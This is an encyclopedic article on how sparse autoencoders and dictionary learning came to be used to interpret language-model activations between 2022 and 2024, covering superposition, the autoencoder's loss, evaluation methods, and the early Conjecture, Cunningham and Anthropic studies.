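# The rise of sparse dictionary learning for language models, 2023 to 2024

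## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is the main tool of sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a long list of directions such that every data point is nearly a sum of a few of them. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Between late 2022 and the end of 2024, it grew from experiments on toy data to dictionaries with millions of entries, which Anthropic and OpenAI trained on their language models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) described dictionary learning as the field's most popular way of decomposing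 a network without labelled data.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is called an activation. Someone who wants to know what the model is doing at that point can inspect the activation, but its numbers are unlabeled.

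The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic developed this description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

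Neurons sit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between tokens. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. So halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have fed into the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

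Neurons were the best candidates for parts of a network that could be interpreted one at a time. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons special directions, and a meaningful property may well line up with one of them. The residual stream has no such special directions, because rotating it, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give the same model in different coordinates.

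### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are easy to interpret, but many are not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what became the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the three had some subtle trait in common, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no shared property. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is called polysemantic.

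Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of input, apparently in greater numbers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model whose workings nobody could explain. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

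Neurons with several meanings are a serious obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to follow a computation from one part of a model to the next. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

Researchers wanted to study features, the properties of the input that a model represents, instead of neurons. The term "feature" has never had a firm definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include a mixture of cat and car. The second, "any property a human understands", excludes properties that a network may have discovered but humans have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently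 large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that this was slightly circular. In practice, most work assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space. The classic support for this comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues already had a guess at where polysemantic neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that cleanly detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still separate them, and the network has saved a neuron. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition.

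The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are not enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Geometry makes it plausible that a model could represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. These directions can overlap slightly, so when one feature is active, a measurement along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it. Sparsity limits this interference because, if each feature is absent from most inputs, few are active at once and their overlaps seldom add up. A function like ReLU can then cut off the small amounts that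 remain.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

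*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colour to show why sparsity makes it possible to recover values that have been compressed into fewer dimensions. It represents the three primaries as arrows at 120 degrees in a plane: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each lands on the same point, so no method can tell the two colours apart from the point alone. Forbidding mixtures of all three primaries means that every point in the plane comes from exactly one mixture, but it also rules out salmon and white.

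One matrix and a ReLU can recover the active features from the mixture. Full red plus full green gives the point (1/2, √3/2). Projecting that point onto the three directions gives 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, leaving red and green at half strength. For d neurons and n features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with evenly spread directions this method identifies every set of active features up to a size of order √d, and that if the active features are random, it succeeds with high probability up to order d/log n. Success therefore depends much less on the total number of features than on how many are active at once.

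All this concerns toy networks and idealised features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still could not say whether the hypothesis was valid or merely useful.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly there and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions. The group had tried to train language models whose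 neurons were so sparse that superposition could not arise, but the neurons were still polysemantic. That left the option of training a model in the ordinary way and looking for better units inside it afterwards.

### How the autoencoder works

Finding overlapping directions, of which only a few are active at a time, is an old problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) identifies it with sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied in 1997 while investigating how the visual cortex might encode images. Signal processing also relies on sparsity. JPEG compresses a picture by keeping a few strong components, and compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than there are unknowns.

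Familiar tools such as principal component analysis are no help here, because they cannot find more directions than the data has dimensions. Dictionary learning can. Bricken and colleagues write each activation as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where x is the activation, each d_i is a direction of length one, f_i(x) is the amount of that direction present in x, and b is a constant offset. The sum runs over all the directions in the dictionary, but for any given x nearly all of the f_i(x) should be zero.

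The autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns the directions and the amounts together. Its encoder computes the amounts,

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

its decoder rebuilds the activation,

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

and training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues |
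|---|---|---|
| x | the activation | 512 numbers |
| b_d | learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back; the b of the first formula | 512 numbers |
| W_e | encoder weights, one row per hidden unit; the row sets what the unit detects | 4,096 × 512 |
| b_e | one offset per hidden unit; a negative value keeps the unit off unless its row matches x well | 4,096 numbers |
| f(x) | values of the hidden units, all zero or positive | 4,096 numbers |
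| W_d | decoder weights, the dictionary itself; column i is the direction d_i | 512 × 4,096 |
| x̂ | the reconstruction of x | 512 numbers |
| λ | weight of the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses | one number |

Many papers call the hidden units "features". Sharkey and colleagues call them "latents", which distinguishes the units the autoencoder has learned from properties the language model may or may not represent.

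The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent values and pushes most of them to zero. The aim is to keep the number of active latents low, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty is used instead, although it also shrinks the latents that stay active. The directions must have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without turning off any latents, by making every direction longer and every latent value smaller.

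An example with two neurons shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6), there are no offsets, and the dictionary contains the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. A single latent at 2.0 reconstructs x exactly, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the L1 penalty is 2.0. Using the neurons as the dictionary, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reconstructs x exactly, but this takes two active latents, at 1.2 and 1.6, and the penalty is 2.8. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the shared direction is better only because its penalty is lower. No exact reconstruction can have a penalty below 2.0, because x has length 2.0 and every dictionary direction has length one.

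The encoder still has to compute that answer. An encoder row equal to d gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0, which is correct. But if the dictionary also holds a latent for the direction (1, 0), and its encoder row is (1, 0), that latent will activate at 1.2 and make the reconstruction wrong. Tilting its row to (1, −0.75) fixes this, because the latent then gives 0 on x and still gives 1 on the input (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder rows that tilted away from each other. For that reason, they let the encoder and decoder weights differ. Cunningham and colleagues made the two share weights, which halves the memory. This did no harm on the residual stream, but they noticed some loss in performance on MLP activations.

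Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for dictionary learning before settling on the sparse autoencoder, which is rather weak. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets; they trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They were also concerned that a very powerful algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot use. Recovering sparse signals exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the model cannot be doing it internally. An autoencoder with one linear map and a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own layers.

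Training needs no labels or list of concepts to look for. It also doesn't use what the model does with an activation afterwards, so those effects can serve as an independent check. A recurring problem is that some latents, called dead latents, never or almost never activate and so waste places in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to point at activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

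### How researchers judge a dictionary

Two of the usual measures come from the loss. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of latents active on a token, and reconstruction error is how far the autoencoder's output is from its input. Improving one tends to worsen the other. With λ at zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct almost everything with hundreds of latents active at once, which doesn't help anyone understand the model. A very large λ turns nearly all the latents off. Researchers therefore train several dictionaries and compare them at equal sparsity, or plot one measure against the other. Good results on both measures don't guarantee a useful explanation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could assign one latent to every data point, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing.

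Even a small reconstruction error may affect something the model needs. So researchers also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually score the result on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and a model with the layer's output replaced by zeros gets 0%. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues scored 79%. They advised caution about this figure because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. They also found that a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP layer could score about as high.

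None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. People can check by reading through examples, but this is slow, and a dictionary may have millions of entries. Researchers commonly use automated interpretation instead, in which one language model describes a latent and a score measures how well the description predicts when the latent activates. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) devised the method for neurons at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the much smaller GPT-2, and others applied it to latents.

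An explainer model is given passages on which the latent is active, marked with its value at each token, and writes a short description of the latent. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, gets the description and some new passages without the values, and predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 for perfect prediction and around 0 for a useless description. In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude 2 was given up to 49 examples and then made 540 predictions per latent, on a scale from 0 to 9. Cunningham and colleagues reported the scores for the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one described as responding to actions performed by a subject or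 object scored −0.11.

How well a description scores depends heavily on which passages are used to test it. A common method mixes the passages with the highest activations and random ones. This uses fewer resources but makes the description look more accurate than it is, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activations.

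In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) turned the test into a yes-or-no question, reasoning that a latent is off in more than 99.99% of contexts and that knowing when it is on is most of the task. For their detection score, a model uses the description to predict whether a whole passage activates the latent. For their fuzzing score, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right words but misses the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Both scores still test a description only against the input. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but whose triggers in the text have no simple description.

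On synthetic data, the researcher picks the true directions, mixes them, and can check afterwards whether the autoencoder has found them. The same check isn't possible on a language model, because nobody knows its true features, how many there are, or whether the model is made of features at all. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether features are real components or a convenient description after the fact. They looked for a single metric that could serve as a test loss. One candidate scored dictionaries by how short a total description of the data they gave, but it did not track how understandable the latents were, and sometimes ranked a dictionary with hundreds of active latents per token above a much sparser one. In the end they trusted no metric more than human judgement, and one of them scored latents and neurons by hand without knowing which was which.

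## Who first applied sparse autoencoders to language models?

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, appear to have been the first to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a transformer language model. They published their work in December 2022, but their results on real activations were inconclusive. The first convincing results from autoencoders came in 2023. Another group had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, using a different algorithm.

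### Dictionary learning on words and on BERT

Researchers first tried dictionary learning on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words regardless of context. One decomposition of "apple" was 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 other things. At least one group, Subramanian and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder for this, according to Bricken and colleagues. But embeddings are only the input to a language model, and these studies did not look at what a model computes from them.

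*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended dictionary learning to a full transformer, BERT, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. One of the paper's four authors, Bruno Olshausen, had studied sparse coding in the visual cortex in the 1990s. The method minimised much the same loss as a sparse autoencoder, squared error plus an L1 penalty, but had no encoder. Instead, for each batch of 200 vectors, an iterative algorithm took up to 1,000 steps to search for the best sparse coefficients with the dictionary held fixed, then training updated the dictionary by one step. Training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

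They trained one dictionary on all the layers together, which let them trace how a meaning developed from layer to layer. One direction in the dictionary responds at the input to the word "left" in any sense. By layer 4, its strongest examples all use "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier given only the strength of this direction could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another direction responds to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 examples at layer 6 fitted that pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The aim was to find patterns like this one, which few linguists would have thought to look for. The usual method, training a classifier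 to detect a chosen property, can only confirm structure that someone already has in mind.

It is unclear whether this dictionary had more directions than BERT has dimensions. Yun and colleagues write that it typically would, while Bricken and colleagues describe it as having fewer. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the experiment could not have shown a model representing more features than it has dimensions.

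### The experiment of December 2022

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which focused on how neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They proposed three ways of dealing with this superposition. Researchers could build models without it, train a model in the ordinary way and find its overlapping directions afterwards, or train a model with less superposition and decode what remained. The second option is a dictionary learning problem, and its advantage is that it doesn't affect the model's performance.

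Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took up this second option. In mid-December they posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they described as preliminary and incomplete. They began with synthetic data so that they would know the right answer. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and generated about 15 million data points, each a mixture of around five of those directions. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some directions much more common than others and gave some pairs a tendency to appear together. Then they trained autoencoders on the mixtures alone and checked whether the autoencoders recovered the 512 directions.

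Their measure of success was the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For true directions g_1 to g_n and learned directions d_j,

MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(g_i, d_j)

so each true direction is paired with the learned direction closest to it, and the n similarities are averaged. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches score 1 and 0.8, and the MMCS is 0.9. Learned directions that match nothing don't lower the score, and neither do duplicates, which the three researchers counted as a weakness.

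The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, since it could have found some other set of directions that gave a low loss. The method worked with L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of directions, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. With too small a penalty, an autoencoder could reconstruct the data well and still miss the true directions, so a low reconstruction error was weak evidence that it had found them.

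Nobody can compute the MMCS against the true directions on a real model, so they looked for indirect signs that had worked on the toy data. One was that dead latents appear once the dictionary is too large. Another was that both parts of the loss stay roughly flat while the penalty is in the right range. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two dictionaries that had both found the true directions must be similar, while two that had failed would probably differ.

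These signs did not work when Conjecture moved to the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the loss was inconclusive, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. If the lack of dead latents meant the dictionaries were still too small, then a model with a residual stream of only 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. Conjecture called the evidence for this very weak, but noted that at such a ratio, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them, which made building models without superposition look more attractive.

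Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because many people read too much into it despite the warnings. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. He had also divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the pressure towards sparsity as the dictionaries grew and made good settings harder to find. Logan Smith, an outside researcher, spotted that mistake the following year.

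### The update and the replications

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up with *Minor sparse coding update*, ten slides posted on 30 April 2023 and based on work from January and February. They shrank the language model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16, which left 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the toy data harder, with eight times as many true directions as dimensions instead of twice as many. The plots for the real model now looked much more like those for the toy data. They very tentatively estimated that one MLP layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which perhaps 600 were easy to label.

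In a random sample of 31 latents, one responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to the 9 in dates such as 19xx, and another to commas after numbers. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and several more had odd pairings, such as the token "rational" with the concept of terrorism. They blamed the earlier failure on severe undertraining, which is plausible, but the new model was also far smaller, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The result also left open whether the method would work on a language model of practical use.

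Other researchers took over that question in the summer. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Smith and Hoagy Cunningham wrote their own, reproduced the toy result and shared the code on 2 June. By then, Adam Shai and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had also replicated the result. A replication on small transformers followed on 16 June. In July, Smith reported interpretable latents in an MLP layer of a six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in LaTeX equations, and extended the work to the residual stream. Cunningham then scored the latents with automated interpretation and found them much easier to describe than neurons.

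This work became a paper, which Cunningham and colleagues submitted on 15 September 2023. They reported that their latents scored better than neurons and other decompositions in models of up to 410 million parameters. Smith signed the paper as Logan Riggs, and Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, was the last author. The group posted a revised version on 4 October, the day Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a one-layer model.

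Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* included a short note on using dictionary learning to tackle superposition, with Bricken as first author. An undated post, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, written when Anthropic's public results were still limited to toy models, describes adapting the BERT paper's code to GPT-type models. Its author called the paper the most promising work in the area, but didn't have the computing power to train a dictionary.

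### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

While Conjecture was becoming more interested in building models without superposition, Anthropic was finding that the approach didn't work. The team had expected it to work but to make models perform worse. In the toy networks of 2022, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, though it raised the loss. Performance might drop a lot in a real model, but even a poor language model with one meaning per neuron would have been valuable for research, because researchers could have seen what the features were.

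Anthropic made an early attempt to align features with neurons, using an activation function called SoLU. It increased the number of interpretable neurons but seems to have made others harder to interpret. Adam Jermyn and two co-authors found a toy task on which networks could reach the same loss with either clean or strongly polysemantic neurons, which suggested that training might be steered towards the clean ones without increasing the loss. Later work on more realistic tasks indicated that the equal losses were specific to the toy task.

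In the decisive experiments, Brian Chen trained language models under such strong pressure towards sparsity that neurons typically activated alone. The neurons stayed polysemantic even without superposition.

The earlier example of one neuron and four contexts shows why. The model predicts better when its neuron fires for two contexts than when it fires for one, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The same argument applies to a larger network whose neurons fire one at a time, because each neuron can be considered separately on the inputs where it fires. The network may still predict better when a neuron covers several features vaguely, because fewer features are then ignored.

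The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the same model were scored by squared error, summed over the four predicted probabilities. With a neuron that responds to A alone, the model makes no error on A. It splits its prediction three ways on each of the others, for an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, so the average over all four is 1/2. A neuron that responds to A and B gives the same average, because the error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 in every case. Bricken and colleagues note that if some features matter more than others, squared error can even favour the neuron with one meaning. Because sparse autoencoders train on squared error, unlike language models, the team had a reason to hope that a dictionary learned afterwards could have units with clearer meanings than the model's own neurons.

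Traditional dictionary learning had also disappointed Anthropic, because the standard methods had serious problems with overfitting. Having ruled out the alternatives, and for the reasons of scale described earlier, Anthropic chose the method Conjecture had tried in December 2022.

### How independent were the groups?

Bricken and colleagues write that the work leading up to the September paper investigated sparse autoencoders independently, in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They are generous about priority. They say that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge deserve credit for concentrating on dictionary learning, and especially on the sparse autoencoder, when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. (They also describe the model in the December report as having one layer, when it had six.)

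The groups were nevertheless in close contact. Bricken commented on the December report before it came out, and the report's appendix includes a test of a finding from his 2022 paper that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. Anthropic published the Conjecture researchers' summary of their results alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*. Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's October paper, gave feedback on drafts of the September paper, and four of the September paper's five authors gave feedback on Anthropic's. The fifth, Sharkey, had supervised the September project. Cunningham and colleagues say that the December report motivated their work.

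The Conjecture report's influence on Anthropic is harder to trace. Bricken, who first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for them, had read the report before almost anyone else, so some influence is likely. But he had already been working on closely related networks, and his colleagues had been trying both autoencoders and older dictionary methods on toy problems, so they could well have arrived at the method without the report. Sharkey regards both papers of autumn 2023 as using the method his report identified, or a slight modification of it, and guesses that Conjecture saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months.

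The two papers report separate experiments, but they are not independent discoveries. The teams wrote their own code and studied different models, mostly at different points inside them, so a bug or a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain their agreement. But both teams started from the superposition hypothesis and trained nearly the same autoencoder with the same kind of penalty, so both would have gone wrong in the same way if features are not sparse directions in activation space.

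## What did the two papers of autumn 2023 show?

Both teams found that a sparse autoencoder's latents are easier to interpret than a model's neurons, and that removing a latent changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the latent's description. Cunningham and colleagues studied larger models but gathered much less evidence than Bricken and colleagues, who studied a tiny one. Neither team could say with confidence how much of a model its dictionary explained.

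### Scores on the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues used two models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. The smaller has 70 million parameters and 6 layers, and the larger has 410 million parameters and 24 layers. They trained most of their dictionaries on the residual stream, which is 512 numbers wide in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Each training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

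They judged the latents mainly by automated interpretation. GPT-4 read five passages on which a latent was strongly active and described it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on ten other passages, five with high activations and five random. These are the results for the first five latents in a dictionary for layer 1:

| Latent | GPT-4's description, paraphrased | Score |
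|---|---|---|
| 1-0000 | pieces of people's names, mostly surnames | 0.33 |
| 1-0001 | what a subject or object does | −0.11 |
| 1-0002 | the letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| 1-0003 | the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 1-0004 | legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The five scores average about 0.31. The highest-scoring latent responds to both the number 5 and personal names, so a high score doesn't guarantee a single meaning. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title makes sense only as a comparison with other ways of choosing directions.

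The team compared the latents with four alternatives. Two were crude ones, the residual stream's own dimensions and random directions. The others were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. In the early layers of the smaller model, the latents scored far higher than all four, but by layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the last layer they were barely ahead.

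Either the autoencoders or the scoring may work less well in later layers, and the scores can't show which. Latents near the output are often easiest to describe by the tokens they make more likely, but GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them.

The team checked whether the comparison was fair, since a PCA direction is active on half of the space while a latent stays off until its input passes a threshold. They tested versions of PCA and ICA that allowed only as many active directions per token as the autoencoder did, and this closed only a small part of the gap. When they tested descriptions on random passages alone, scores were much lower, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

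A bigger problem with the comparison is that the residual stream's own dimensions are a weak baseline, since they scored no better than random directions. The natural comparison is with neurons in the MLP layers, where the method had mixed success. Many latents were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

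### Editing one name into another

A description can fit the text that activates a latent even if the model makes no use of that latent. To test for use, Cunningham and colleagues turned to indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The answer is Bob. They ran the model on a second version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and saved the value of every latent at one layer. Then they ran the original sentence and edited the activation x at that layer:

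x′ = x + Σ (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

Here c_j is the value of latent j on the original sentence, c̄_j is its value on the Vanessa sentence, and f_j is its direction. The sum runs over the edited latents. If a latent has the value 0.5 on the original sentence and 2.0 on the Vanessa sentence, the edit adds 1.5 times its direction. This is called patching. If the latents are good, patching a few of them should be enough to make the model predict what it would predict for the Vanessa sentence.

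KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, measured the remaining difference between them. At layer 11 of the larger model, patching reached a given divergence with fewer latents than principal components, and with smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But sparser dictionaries left a larger divergence even when every latent was patched, because they reconstructed less of the activation.

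In one case study, a latent responds almost entirely to apostrophes, with some weak activity on other punctuation. When the team removed it, the prediction that fell most was "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Two other latents respond to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". In another case study, the team took a last-layer latent that predicts closing brackets, switched off latents in each earlier layer, and recorded which removals weakened it. Judging by their labels, the earlier latents detect reasons for a bracket to close, such as a date or an acronym.

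These examples were hand-picked, and the dictionaries as a whole missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 40 is equivalent to a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

### One latent in full

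Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because they could read a latent's effect on the output almost directly from the weights. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of its 512 neurons. They studied the dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. It is less clear what the latent responds to at low values, but low values also have less effect on the model's predictions.

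The latent doesn't activate on all Arabic text. It stays inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which is exactly where a different Arabic latent activates. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and this latent usually responds only to the second, while another responds to the first. Across 40 million tokens, its correlation with a simple computed score for Arabic script was 0.74.

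The team separately tested the latent's effect on the model's output. They multiplied the latent's direction by the weights that lead from the neurons to the vocabulary to find how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The effect was close to zero for most tokens, but Arabic characters and pieces of them formed a small, distinct group that got a strong boost. When the team then set the latent to zero on real text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share.

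Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and clamped the latent, meaning they fixed it at the highest value they had observed. The model wrote Arabic script instead of more numbers.

Anyone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic latent, because the team found no neuron specific to Arabic. They looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, and Arabic appeared in only one neuron's list, which had one Arabic example, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The latent's direction draws on many neurons. 27 of them have a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

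The team picked this latent, along with others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, because a short program can recognise such text. The DNA latent was better than the program. Nearly all the sampled disagreements were real DNA sequences that the program had missed, for instance because they contained a space. No short program could check a latent for fantasy games this way, so these cases show that clean latents exist, but not that they are common.

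### How typical are such latents?

To compare how interpretable latents and neurons were, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random sample without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons, so that weak activations counted as well as strong ones. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for confident, specific explanations that fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median for latents was 12. The gap is very large, but it rests on one author's ratings, and the sample left out 460 latents that were dead or nearly dead.

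Latents also did better than neurons in an automated test of outputs. Claude read a description of a latent or neuron and judged whether that latent or neuron would make given tokens more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that makes the automated scores harder to interpret. They shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and predict. Others fired on subsets of LaTeX or code that nobody could explain. When Claude predicted activations from descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one.

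Human ratings and the output test both favoured the real model, so the team's overall argument still holds. Cunningham and colleagues' main evidence is more open to doubt, because it relied on the kind of score that failed this control. Their patching results are better evidence that the latents affect the model's output.

The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's function, while the largest, with 131,072, recovered 94.5%. The team expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take more latents than the last.

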